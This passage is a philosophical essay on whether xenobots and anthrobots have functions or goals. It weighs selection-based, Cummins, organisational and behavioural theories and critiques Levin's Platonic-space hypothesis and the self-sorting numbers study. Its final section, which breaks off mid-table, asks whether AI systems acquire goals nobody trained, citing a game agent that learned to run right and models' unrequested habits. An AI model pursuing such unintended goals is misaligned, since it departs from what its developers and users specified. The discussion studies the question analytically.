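In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part has the function of doing something if the part is there because it does that thing, and does it as a result of being there. By this definition, pumping blood is a function of the heart, but making a thumping sound is not. The definition seems to let an effect explain its own cause. For example, the philosopher Justin Garson says that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Natural selection solves this puzzle, because flies avoided earlier striped zebras, which helps explain why later zebras have stripes.

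Selected-effect theories define a trait's function as the effect for which past selection favoured it. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe this as the most widely accepted theory that defines functions by their origins, although they reject it.

Karen Neander defended a selection-based theory of function in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). In a passage that David Buller quotes, she defines a part's function as what parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, if this caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

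Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader definition that also covers tools, words and customs. Something can acquire what she calls a proper function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist partly because they did. Or it can be produced by something that already has a function, as a means of performing that function, in which case its own function is "derived". A can opener that works on an entirely new principle isn't a copy of anything, but its function is still to open cans because its maker intended it to.

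Millikan points out that Wright's "because" did not refer to the past, though philosophers often group him with her and Neander. She objects that he never explains how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be there now.

On all three theories, a xenobot's cilia have the function of moving fluid, because frogs have cilia partly for that reason. The skin would have grown cilia whether or not they propelled the xenobot, so propelling it doesn't explain why they are there. But young tadpoles glide on their cilia, and selection may have favoured that too. A xenobot's cilia share this function if it is described as "moving whatever body the cilia grow on", but not if it is described as "moving a tadpole". Philosophers have no agreed way to choose between such descriptions. Anthrobots don't raise this problem, because the cilia in the airway lining never move the body.

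Millikan's main argument for considering history is that parts can fail. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, so its function can't depend on what it can do now. Airway cilia that can't beat because of a mutation are likewise defective. But a small, round anthrobot can stay still even if all its cilia beat, because their pushes cancel out. If the cilia are only for moving fluid, nothing in that anthrobot has failed.

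Derived functions complicate the answer for xenobots that people make to watch them swim. Swimming may be a function of such a xenobot, as opening cans is a function of a can opener. In *But then people argue, what's life?*, Evans reports that Kriegman calls a xenobot a robot because it does useful work, or at least "the rudiments of useful work". But if an embryologist in the 1990s had accidentally left an animal cap in a dish and it had started to swim, it would have had the same cilia without this derived function.

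### Swampman

Critics of historical theories often use an imaginary case from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts and that his words have no meaning, because he has no history of contact with the things he seems to talk about.

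Selected-effect theories of function face a similar problem. They imply that Swampman's heart has no function, because it isn't a copy of earlier hearts and nobody designed it, even though it pumps blood as well as Davidson's did.

Millikan accepts this result for her own example, an accidental double of the reader. She says that what looks like the double's heart is not for circulating blood, and that the double has no purpose even when it scratches an itch. She compares such cases to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even when they know what "gold" means. She intends her definition to describe what functions really are, as "H₂O" describes what water is, so she doesn't think imaginary counterexamples can refute it. Neander disagrees with this defence because she thinks analysing concepts is important in philosophy of science.

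There are several replies to Millikan:

- **The heart plainly has a function.** If it began to fail, a doctor would know what had gone wrong. Millikan could answer that the doctor is judging it by its resemblance to hearts that do have a history.
- **There are two kinds of function.** Swampman's heart has a present role in his circulation but no historical function. This makes the dispute partly about words.
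- **Swampman soon acquires a history.** If learning can create functions, some connections in his brain could have them within days.

A xenobot is a much less extreme case than Swampman because its cells have a selection history, so we can say what many of its parts are for.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Garson has widened selected-effect theory so that selection doesn't require reproduction. In his version, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or last better than its rivals in a population. Connections between neurons can acquire functions this way if some last because of what they do while competing ones disappear. Learning by trial and error can create functions too. A rat may keep pressing a lever because pressing it produced food, although none of its ancestors saw a lever.

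One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks don't form a population in the relevant sense, because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

Under this theory, a xenobot's cilia could acquire the function of propelling it during its short life if ciliated cells competed for space on its surface and the ones that propelled it best displaced the others. There is no evidence so far that this happens. Researchers could test for it by letting some xenobots swim, holding others in place while their cilia beat, and comparing which ciliated cells survive. A difference would show that swimming affects which cells survive, but researchers would still have to check that the surviving cells were the better propellers.

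### Functions from what a part does now

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins rejects the idea that a part's function explains why it is there. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. People have used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time may be the stone's function, but that doesn't explain why it is there.

For Cummins, functions instead explain how a larger system is able to do something. His definition can be written as follows:

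Relative to a correct explanation of how a system can do *G*, a part of the system has the function of doing *F* if it can do *F* in that system and this ability is part of the explanation.

A xenobot's cilia help it gather particles by propelling it into them. Propelling the xenobot is therefore one of the cilia's functions relative to an explanation of how it gathers particles, whether or not they were selected for doing so.

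A part can easily have a function of this kind. Relative to an explanation of how a xenobot uses up its yolk, the same cilia have the function of burning fuel. Cummins accepts that talk of functions suits some explanations better than others. It is most useful when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the way the parts are organised explains much of what the whole can do. His example of a trivial explanation is one that accounts for the noise of the circulation by adding up the noises of its parts.

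Swimming makes a weak case for a goal or function if it is only the sum of many small pushes. The diamond-shaped AggreBots make a stronger case. The same four balls tended to loop in one arrangement and spin in another, so their organisation explains a difference in movement that the abilities of the separate balls do not.

Millikan thinks Cummins describes what it is to function *as* something, not to have a purpose. Clouds function as rain makers in the water cycle, but making rain isn't their purpose. In a later paper, Millikan treats exaptations and biologically useful spandrels as kinds of Cummins function. A xenobot's swimming has no known biological use, so it wouldn't count as a useful spandrel.

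Cummins also questions how much selection explains. Freshwater protozoa have a small pump, the contractile vacuole, that removes excess water. Some marine protozoa have one too, although they don't have excess water. He argues that the same processes build the pump in both, and that what the pump does has no effect on those processes. The same is true of frog skin, which grows cilia whether or not they will be useful. A selected-effect theorist can reply that selection explains why the genes for building these parts have survived, not how any one individual builds them.

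### Does a xenobot maintain itself?

The physician Galen explained the parts of the body by how they promote the activities of the whole organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Modern organisational theories develop a similar idea. In the version that Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, a part has an organisational function if it meets three conditions:

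- The part helps to maintain the system it belongs to.
- The system produces and maintains the part.
- The system has different parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising more wax, but it lacks distinct parts with different roles. An ordinary heart and Swampman's heart both meet all three conditions.

Garson has objected that this approach implies too many things have functions. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider (2024) replies that closure of constraints is a deliberately general model and that critics misunderstand how the theory uses abstraction. "Closure of constraints" means the structures guiding a system's processes depend on one another for their upkeep.

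It is less clear that a xenobot maintains itself, since it lives for only about ten days on stored yolk. But a short life without food doesn't rule out self-maintenance. Adult mayflies don't eat either, and their organs still have functions.

A more difficult question is whether the xenobot maintains itself as a whole or whether each cell just keeps itself alive. Each cell has its own yolk, but the sealed skin also protects the cells inside. Researchers could test how much the cells depend on one another by comparing how long they live in a xenobot and separately in the same solution.

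In Bioethics Today's *Living robots*, Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins find it puzzling whether xenobots are organisms. They note that xenobots swim as a unit and that their cells reattach after a cut. Reattachment is more relevant to organisational theories, because a boat also moves as a unit but doesn't maintain itself.

The cilia meet the condition that the system produces them, but it is doubtful that they help maintain the system. Swimming uses up yolk and can't help a xenobot feed, because it has no mouth. But moving water over the skin might supply oxygen or remove bacteria. The muscle-driven xenobots lived for at least a week without cilia, so xenobots don't need any such benefit to survive that long.

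Researchers could compare the lifespans of xenobots that swim freely, xenobots that are held in place but whose cilia still beat, and xenobots whose cilia don't beat. If the first two groups lived equally long and the third died sooner, the cilia would help xenobots survive by moving fluid. If the free swimmers lived longest, propelling the xenobot would probably be an organisational function too.

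Some theorists in this tradition still consider history important. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) includes the historical origins and evolution of autonomy in its account. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) bases natural agency on a history in which organisms counteract entropy, make their own components and reproduce. Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own. Xenobots are harder to place because their cells make their own components, but xenobots don't reproduce in the ordinary sense.

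### Goals without a history

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) describes a long-standing contrast between artefacts, whose purpose comes from outside, and organisms, which seem to have purposes of their own. Behavioural theories of goals apply to both because they depend on what a system does, not where it came from.

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback. A homing torpedo, for example, uses signals from its target to correct its course. It would do so even if its parts had come together by accident. One objection is that a cat waiting at an empty mousehole seems to have a goal, even though there is no mouse for it to receive signals from.

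Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel concentrated on patterns of behaviour. Sommerhoff asked whether a system would have responded differently, and in the right way, if its circumstances had been different. Nagel emphasised persistence (continuing towards an end state despite disturbances) and plasticity (being able to reach that state by different routes).

Nagel also responded to the case of the marble in a bowl by requiring the variables that control the behaviour to be independent of one another. A marble's position determines the force that returns it to the bottom, so these two variables are not independent. An animal's temperature and its sweating are linked too, but a drug can stop the sweating while the animal stays hot.

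The same distinction applies to how a xenobot's wounds heal. If the pull on the torn edges depends only on how far the tissue has stretched, healing is like the marble. If the cells pull harder while a gap remains, even without a change in stretch, the case for a goal is stronger.

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock think that a larger surrounding field directs goal-directed things. A bacterium in a cloud of sugar can wander, but the sugar concentration guides it wherever it goes within the cloud. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, McShea applies the idea to human motivation, suggesting that a large-scale pattern of brain activity directs the smaller-scale activity behind moving, thinking and talking. One difficulty is that a marble is also surrounded by a field, gravity. Defenders of the theory must either exclude the marble or accept that it has a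 goal to some slight degree.

In the same conversation, Levin gives a practical test for goals. He thinks we can say that a system has goals if we can efficiently change what it does by altering its goal, and it then pursues the new goal without further help. His example is a flatworm whose electrical pattern determines how many heads its pieces will grow. Researchers can change the pattern in a one-headed worm. The worm keeps its one head until it is injured, and then it regenerates with two.

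| Approach | What researchers would need to observe in a xenobot |
|---|---|
| Feedback | A signal that varies with distance from a target, and loss of steering when they block it |
| Persistence and plasticity | Recovery from different disturbances by different routes |
| A surrounding field | A change of course when they move the field, and wandering when they remove it |
| Levin's test | A stored target that they can change, after which the xenobot pursues the new target unaided |

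Swimming does not by itself meet any of these requirements. Rearranging an AggreBot's cilia is the kind of rewiring that Levin contrasts with changing a goal.

### The argument from biobots

Swampman is imaginary, but biobots are real, so they might provide better evidence against selected-effect theories. The argument would go as follows:

1. A biobot has a goal, or its parts have a function, that depends on its new body.
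2. Selection never gave it that goal or function.
3. According to selected-effect theories, all goals and functions come from selection.
4. Therefore, selected-effect theories are wrong.

**Do biobots have new goals or functions?** A sceptic can deny premise 1 by saying that swimming is only a by-product. A defender could reply that the cilia have a Cummins function, but this won't persuade a selected-effect theorist, who denies that such functions are purposes. It would be better to reply with evidence of steering, because Millikan accepts complicated goal-directed behaviour as a sign of purpose.

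In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, McShea objects that selection may still play a part, because evolved parts and abilities can work in new settings. Fruit flies can grow legs on their heads, but selection still explains why they have legs. Some evolved abilities may be very general. Two people who have never carried a couch upstairs can find a way to do it because they can tell when their cooperation is working. McShea suggests that this ability evolved in early primates that hunted together.

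Levin agrees that biobots reuse old abilities but doesn't think this explains everything they do. He says that as the circumstances become stranger, the reused pieces become smaller, until only physics and mathematics remain. This reply works only if biobots do something that no general evolved ability explains.

Levin's own view of evolution may weaken this argument against selected-effect theories. He thinks selection favours the ability to cope with unfamiliar circumstances. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* similarly proposes that evolution produced cells that can form either frog skin or a free-moving creature. When a flatfish matches a chequered tank floor that none of its ancestors encountered, its new pattern still has the function of hiding it, which Millikan calls a derived function. If selection likewise favoured cells that could form working bodies in new circumstances, a xenobot's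 swimming might have a derived function too.

But an ability to cope with new circumstances doesn't have to come entirely from selection. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, examines challenges from developmental biology to the idea that natural selection is the only adaptive force in evolution. If development can produce useful new forms, a body might have abilities that suit it before selection has favoured them.

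**Do selected-effect theories rule out such goals?** A theorist could accept that a biobot has a behavioural goal and deny only that it has a selected-effect function. On that view, premise 3 is false. But Millikan claims that complicated goal-directed things never exist without corresponding proper functions. She calls the right present abilities "an infallible index" of proper functions, much as red litmus paper indicates acid. This is a claim about the real world, so a biobot could disprove it.

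Millikan might treat one such biobot as a strange exception, like litmus paper that turned red in a neutral liquid. That would be less convincing if laboratories could make thousands of them. She could also say that there is more than one kind of purpose, just as jade turned out to be two different minerals. Selected-effect theories would then explain one kind but not all.

ProSocial World's *Why Teleology is the Elephant in Evolutionary Theory's Room* (2023) offers a different challenge, a thought experiment in which scientists make a new species from simple molecules. The first members can sustain themselves and reproduce before selection has acted on them. Under a selected-effect theory, the species' parts acquire functions only after selection among the descendants, even if the parts work the same way throughout. Critics find this delay implausible. A selected-effect theorist can accept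 it, because the later parts exist for a different reason than the first ones.

### Goals without desires

Even if a biobot had a goal in the behavioural sense, it wouldn't necessarily represent that goal, desire it or benefit from reaching it. According to Babcock in the Thoughtforms Life conversation, Garson thinks goals do require representations, mainly mental ones. But a bacterium can find sugar without representing where the sugar is.

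Levin uses "representation" more broadly. He applies it to the flatworm's electrical pattern because the pattern can specify two heads while the worm still has one. He also calls the pattern mental, though he doesn't mean it requires a brain. McShea agrees with much of the physical explanation but worries that people will take this language to mean that something non-physical controls the body.

Levin wonders whether anthrobots made from a smoker's cells would seek out nicotine, though he has no data on this. If they did, reaching nicotine would be a behavioural goal, but moving towards it would not show that they had anything like a smoker's desire for a cigarette. That desire can combine with beliefs about where to buy one, conflict with a wish to quit, and persist while the smoker sits still.

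Reaching a goal doesn't have to be good for the system that reaches it. A homing torpedo, for example, destroys itself when it hits its target. On organisational theories, damage is bad for a xenobot because it threatens the xenobot's continued existence. But drought is bad for a plant in the same sense, and we can't infer from that whether the plant feels anything.

Levin also says cells have a "stress" response that increases with the difference between their present state and their target. He says anti-anxiety drugs can reduce how hard embryos and regenerating organs work to correct this difference. Stress here means a response to error, so the drugs' effect isn't evidence that the cells were anxious.

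## Do new living forms draw on a latent space of patterns?

To explain what reused cell abilities can't, Levin proposes that new bodies also draw on a structured space of patterns, which gives them abilities that natural selection did not shape. A modest version of this hypothesis is clearly right, because mathematics and physics limit what cells can build. A bolder version treats the patterns as causes or even as minds, and the evidence for it is poor. Levin's model case, a row of numbers that sort themselves, behaves as we would expect from its rules. Xenobots and anthrobots move alike, but that could be because both are balls covered in cilia.

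### What Levin proposes

In *Ingressing Minds*, a 2025 preprint, Levin describes the usual view that genes and environment shape living things. People who hold this view also accept that complex systems have surprising properties, but treat these as extra facts that just happen to be true. Levin asks where such facts come from. In a talk, *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, he also asks what specifies the end states that cells work towards when they build or repair a body, if neither past selection nor the environment does.

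His answer is that patterns exist in a space of their own before any body uses them. He calls this space Platonic, after Plato's idea that perfect forms exist apart from the physical things that resemble them, though he doesn't follow Plato closely. Some of the patterns are mathematical, and others are ways of behaving. In his view, a body is an interface through which patterns enter the physical world, or "ingress". A xenobot is a new interface, so it might show behaviour that no frog ever had.

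Cicadas show why someone might find this idea attractive. Some American cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators whose populations peak on a shorter cycle. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle could meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time they emerged, but those with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. Selection may have favoured a 13-year cycle, but neither selection nor the environment made 13 prime.

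The Critical Thinking Academy's *Michael Levin's Platonic Space Argument* (2025), a critical blog post, sets out the reasoning in three steps. The first is that specific mathematical facts explain some features of physics and biology. The second is that we can account for the role of those facts in the explanation if they exist independently of minds and of the physical world. The third is that no physical fact or evolutionary history can account for that role instead. The argument depends mostly on the third step, because the second shows only that a Platonic space would be one possible explanation.

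### Possibilities or causes?

"Latent space" can simply mean the range of things a system could do but mostly hasn't done. Gumuskaya and colleagues use the phrase this way when they ask what working shapes unedited cells could form. The rules of chess similarly allow a vast number of positions that nobody has played. We can discover surprising facts about those positions, but they don't cause any piece to move.

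This weak reading leaves plenty for genes and environment to explain. When Gumuskaya and colleagues grew anthrobots in a thicker medium, the bots were smaller and fewer of them moved. Halving or doubling the number of starting cells also changed the bots' size and movement. The cells and their conditions determine which of the outcomes allowed by physics and mathematics occurs.

Levin makes a stronger claim, that "some of the causal input into mind and life originates outside the physical world", as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space*. That piece describes his view as a kind of dualism, in which minds are not wholly physical, and of panpsychism, in which mind is widespread in nature. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he suggests that even mathematics is the behaviour of a kind of being that lives in a latent space. In *A Platonic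 Space background for questions in consciousness*, he writes that we are patterns that enter the world through our bodies.

Levin argues that patterns are causes by using a definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, under which A causes B if changing A would have changed B. This works well for experiments, where researchers can rearrange a biobot's cilia and see whether its path changes. But nobody can change whether 13 is prime. We could imagine cicadas with a 12-year cycle, but that would change the cicadas and not the arithmetic. Philosophers sometimes ask what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, but no experiment can make one false, so this definition gives Levin less support than he thinks.

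In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Resnik suggests to Levin a middle position in which the patterns could be real and exist before the organism, yet still be part of the physical world. This keeps most of what Levin needs for his research without adding a second, non-physical realm.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Cells are complicated, so a surprising ability in a biobot could always come from some mechanism that nobody has found. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, avoided this problem by studying a system with nothing hidden in it. They took three standard methods of putting numbers in order, which a central program normally carries out, and had each number move itself instead:

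- **Bubble:** a number swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- **Insertion:** a number waits until everything to its left is in order, then moves left one place at a time past larger numbers.
- **Selection:** a number tries to take first place. If a smaller number is already there, it tries second place, then third, and so on. It can jump any distance.

The team ran each version 100 times on rows of 100 numbers, and every version sorted them. The team then made some numbers defective. A defective number never started a swap, and in some runs the others couldn't move it either.

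With three immovable numbers in the row, an average of 5.37 numbers ended up out of order under the bubble rule and 2.91 under the selection rule. This makes sense, because a bubble number can't get past an immovable neighbour but a selection number can jump over it. When other numbers could push the defective ones along, the bubble rule did better, with 2.64 out of order against 13.24 under the selection rule.

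Zhang and colleagues were more interested in detours. Following the psychologist William James, they treated the ability to move temporarily away from a goal to get around an obstacle as a sign of intelligence. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood can't do this, because they only press harder against it. The team measured progress by the share of numbers larger than the number to their left, and found that this share sometimes fell before rising again.

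In one of their examples, a 3 can't get into third place. The row below fits their description, with the immovable number in bold. The first number in a row always counts as in order.

| Row | In order relative to the left neighbour | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 **4** 5 6 3 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| 1 2 **4** 3 6 5 | 4 of 6 | 2 |
| 1 2 **4** 3 5 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |

The 3 moves to fourth place, which sends the 5 to the end, and then the 5 and 6 swap. By the team's measure, the row gets worse and then recovers. The last column counts every pair with a larger number before a smaller one, whether or not they are neighbours. By that measure the row improves at every step, so there is no detour.

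This is always true for the bubble and insertion rules. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so each swap reduces the number of wrong pairs by one. A random row of 100 numbers has 2,475 wrong pairs on average, so sorting it should take that many swaps on average. The team's averages were 2,449 for bubble and 2,483 for insertion.

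Bubble and insertion are also the two rules for which Zhang and colleagues report more backtracking when more numbers are defective. The backtracking score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion as defective numbers increased from none to three. But under these rules numbers swap only with their neighbours and can't go round an obstacle, so the scores must have risen for some other reason. Selection numbers can jump over an obstacle, but the team found no clear trend for them.

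### Why like rules cluster

The study's most surprising result was that, in rows where some numbers followed one rule and some another, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster partway through sorting. The team assigned the rules at random, so at the start about half the numbers had a left neighbour with the same rule. That share rose during sorting but had returned to a half by the end, because each number's final place depends on its value and not on its rule. No line of code makes the numbers cluster, and none of the rules takes into account which rule a number follows.

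An invented row of six numbers shows how this can happen anyway. *b* marks a bubble number and *s* a selection number. For simplicity, the selection numbers make their jumps first.

| Step | Row | Neighbouring pairs with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6b 5s 4b 3s 2b 1s | 0 of 5 |
| 1 jumps to first place | 1s 5s 4b 3s 2b 6b | 2 of 5 |
| 3 jumps to second place | 1s 3s 4b 5s 2b 6b | 2 of 5 |
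| 2 moves left past 5 and 4 | 1s 3s 2b 4b 5s 6b | 2 of 5 |
| 2 moves left past 3 | 1s 2b 3s 4b 5s 6b | 0 of 5 |

The small numbers that follow selection sort reach the left end quickly and stay next to each other until a slower number that follows bubble sort moves in between them. Marathon runners likewise end up among others of similar speed without looking for them, and lining them up by race number afterward would break up those groups.

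Zhang and colleagues considered the same explanation. Numbers following the Selection rule sorted a row in about 1,096 swaps, less than half as many as the others needed. The team also ran rows in which the two labels stood for the same rule, to check how much clustering would appear by chance.

| Mixture | Peak share, different rules | Peak share, same rule under two labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
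| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The control peaks are above a half, probably because the share fluctuates by chance and a peak is its highest point. The last column is therefore the fair measure of clustering, and it shows a real but modest effect. The effect is smallest for bubble and insertion, which need about the same number of swaps. The remaining 0.04 might be due to timing, because insertion numbers have to wait for the numbers to their left and bubble numbers don't.

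In another version, the team used ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. Copies of the same number can go in any order, so clusters could survive to the end. Clusters survived in the two mixtures that included selection, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed could explain this. They also write that both shares are higher than the peaks for rows without repeated numbers, but one of those peaks is 0.72 in the table, which is higher than both.

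### Is clustering a goal?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clustering may aim for a particular value, such as 0.69, but a system can settle at a value without aiming for it. When the team mixed selection numbers sorting upwards with bubble numbers sorting downwards, the rows stopped changing overall with about 42.5% of the numbers in ascending order. None of the rules aimed for 42.5%, which was where the opposing effects of the two groups balanced.

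Under the working definition, clustering would be a goal if the numbers restored it after a disturbance. A researcher could stop a run when clustering peaked, reassign the rules at random and let the sorting continue. Some new clusters might form just because the two rules still work at different speeds, so the researcher could slow the selection numbers until both groups progressed at the same rate. If the clusters still re-formed, speed would not be the cause. The team has published its code, so this experiment would be easy to run.

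Sorting is a better candidate for a goal than clustering, since the rows reach the same order from any start. But the programmers chose that order. Clustering matters more to Levin because they didn't choose it, though there is no sign that the numbers return to it after being disturbed.

The team also predicts that if researchers mixed stem cells from two species of flatworm in one body, the cells would form islands of each species, even if both kinds were equally sticky. This wouldn't be evidence for a Platonic space, because ordinary mechanics could also produce the islands. *Cell Sorting in an Active Nematic Vertex Model* (2024) describes simulated tissue in which cells separate because they push and pull on their neighbours differently.

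### Order from physics

Biologists were looking for sources of form other than selection long before Levin. In *On Growth and Form* (1917), D'Arcy Thompson argued that physical forces shape many living things directly. He compared jellyfish with drops of one liquid sinking through another.

In the 1960s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated genes as switches wired at random, each turning on or off depending on two others. A network of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ possible states, but it usually settles into one of a few short, repeating cycles. Nobody had selected the networks for being orderly, and Kauffman called the result "order for free". He compared the cycles to cell types.

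The developmental biologist Stuart Newman applies a similar idea to tissues. He argues that clumps of sticky cells are inherently able to form hollow balls, layers and tubes. On his account, the first animals took these forms because of physics, and genes later made the forms more reliable. Anthrobots fit this account well, because the airway cells they are made from stick together and have distinct tops and bottoms, and such cells tend to form hollow balls.

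All three men offer versions of the weak reading and supply mechanisms for it. They agree with Levin that some order arises without selection having to produce it, but they attribute that order to matter. Levin has also worked on such a mechanism. *Natural Induction* (2024), which the Levin Lab lists among its publications, proposes that a network of slightly yielding springs can become better at settling into low-energy arrangements if something repeatedly jolts it. The network improves without selection or anything beyond physics.

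Physics explains the shapes of biobots better than their effects on other cells. Surface tension may explain why an anthrobot is round, but not why neurons grew beneath bridges of fused anthrobots.

### A prepaid lunch

Selection may also have produced these abilities in advance, by favouring cells that can cope with conditions no ancestor met. Similarly, someone who has learned to read can read books written later, and we don't need a separate explanation for each one.

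Levin accepts much of this. Hbar Journal's *A Cure For Mind-Blindness* quotes him as saying that evolution doesn't make solutions to problems but "makes cognitive exploration vehicles". He adds that we can use living things to map the Platonic realm. For Levin, flexible cells are exploring something that already exists. On the alternative account, the cells' evolved machinery and the physics around them are enough to explain the new forms.

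If past selection produced the flexibility seen in biobots, that flexibility should depend on particular genes, and cells should cope better with problems that resemble those their ancestors faced. Researchers could test this by comparing related animals that differ in whether they regrow lost parts. If selection for repair also produced the flexibility, cells from the good regenerators should form working bodies under a wider range of conditions. If the cells did equally well whatever their ancestors had faced, generic physics would look more likely as the explanation, and Levin could also cite the result as support for a latent space of patterns.

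### Why both kinds of biobot circle

Xenobots and anthrobots come from different species, tissues and stages of life. Yet a xenobot that is circling in one period of observation has a 95% chance of still circling in the next, and an anthrobot has a 92% chance. Perhaps they behave so similarly because both draw on the same pattern.

The numbers differ more than they appear to, because small differences matter more near 100%. If the xenobots' periods also last 30 seconds, the same calculation gives about ten minutes of circling at a time for xenobots, compared with about six for anthrobots.

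Simple physics explains the remaining similarity. At this size, the drag of the water overwhelms momentum, so a biobot goes only where its cilia are pushing it at that moment. If the cilia push steadily but unevenly, the bot moves forward and turns at constant rates, tracing a circle on the bottom of a dish and a corkscrew in open water. A bot that swims at 20 micrometres per second and turns 12 degrees per second completes a circle about 190 micrometres across every 30 seconds.

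This also explains why both kinds of biobot keep circling for longer than they keep going straight. A slight change in the push bends a straight path but only makes a circle a little wider or tighter. We should therefore expect much the same behaviour from any ciliated ball with a fairly stable arrangement of cilia, whatever animal it came from.

Muscle-driven xenobots would be a better test. If they switched between circles and straight lines with the same probabilities as the ciliated bots, the mechanics of ciliated balls could not explain the match.

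### Critics and replies

The blog Dilettante Miscelanea (2026) makes the same objection more generally. It argues that physical constraints are themselves causes, which mathematics only describes, and that a pattern that turns up in many places is evidence of a shared constraint, not of a Platonic realm. The blog also accuses Levin of "cognitive inflation", meaning that he starts from real evidence of goal-directed behaviour in living things and then applies words such as "learn" and "explore" to simpler and simpler systems.

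Some of the criticism is older than the hypothesis. According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger published a caustic post called "Why TAME is lame". People can accept TAME, the framework Levin set out in *Mind Everywhere*, without believing in a Platonic space.

*Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a March 2026 forum post by a user called vladiim, takes up an argument against the sorting study from Brett Hall's podcast. The argument is that once each number moves itself, the researchers are studying a group of simple agents rather than the original algorithm, and people have known for decades that such groups form unexpected patterns. This is a fair objection to the idea that the clustering had been hidden in familiar code all along. But vladiim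 goes too far in saying that agents with different rules will obviously separate, since the numbers following the bubble and insertion rules hardly did.

Zhang and colleagues write that there is "no magic here", and that everything in the rows follows from the rules. They argue that such behaviour is still very hard to predict, and that we may need other concepts to predict and use it. That is a reasonable case for more experiments, but it doesn't require the patterns to be causes.

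Levin's main reply is that his view is useful. He told Resnik that he can't disprove the view that these surprises simply happen in the physical world, but that he finds it "defeatist and anti-science". He would rather treat them as parts of a structured space that researchers can explore systematically than as a random grab bag. However, his critics can reject that space without treating the surprises as random. Thompson, Kauffman and Newman all looked systematically for order in physics.

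A mistaken idea can also be useful. Johannes Kepler wrongly believed that the five Platonic solids determined the spacing of the planets' orbits. The idea kept him working on the planets until he found the laws that describe their motion. Levin's hypothesis could inspire good experiments in the same way, and we would have to judge it by their results.

### A prediction that could separate the accounts

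An observation would favour the strong reading only if physics and evolved flexibility didn't also lead us to expect it. Finding the same pattern in similar bodies isn't enough. A surprising result isn't enough either, because people are often surprised by the consequences of rules they wrote themselves.

If there is a structured space of patterns, someone who has mapped part of it in one system should be able to predict what a very different kind of system will do. Levin's group could choose 20 constructs that nobody has built yet, driven by cilia, muscle or motors, and publish the abilities it expects each one to have. A second group would make its own predictions from simulations and the evolutionary history of the cells. If Levin's group predicted clearly better, especially for constructs that have no mechanics in common, its map would contain information that the simulations and evolutionary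 history lack.

Neither the sorting study nor the comparison of biobots' movements was a test of this kind. Researchers interested in the hypothesis have at least talked about testing it, and one part of Thoughtforms Life's *Platonic Space discussion 4* is titled "Testing Platonic feedback".

Even results that clearly favoured Levin's group would fit Resnik's suggestion that the patterns are real but physical. To show that something outside the physical world was acting on a biobot, researchers would need to find the bot doing something its physics doesn't allow. Levin doesn't predict this. He and his co-authors write that the behaviour of living things must be consistent with the physics of their smallest parts.

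## What do biobots suggest about untrained goals in AI?

Biobots do things that selection never favoured in a body like theirs, which is a fair reason to expect surprises from AI systems in new settings. But nobody has shown that a biobot has a goal, so biobots give us little reason to expect those surprises to be goals. Experiments on AI are more informative. Language models have consistent preferences and habits that their developers do not seem to have asked for. So far, though, their most goal-directed behaviour has been directed at tasks that people gave them, and nobody has shown that their unrequested habits are goals.

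Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Post-training adjusts the weights again so that the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Each stage has its own training objective, the quantity it adjusts the weights to improve. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

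### What "outside the objective" can mean

There are at least five ways an AI system could acquire a goal that nobody specified, and most of them have no counterpart in biobots.

| Where the goal comes from | Example | Is it like a biobot? |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-in for the objective | An agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game learns to run right | No, because training rewarded running right |
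| Human text | A model picks up the tastes of the people who wrote its training text | No, because cells have no text to learn from |
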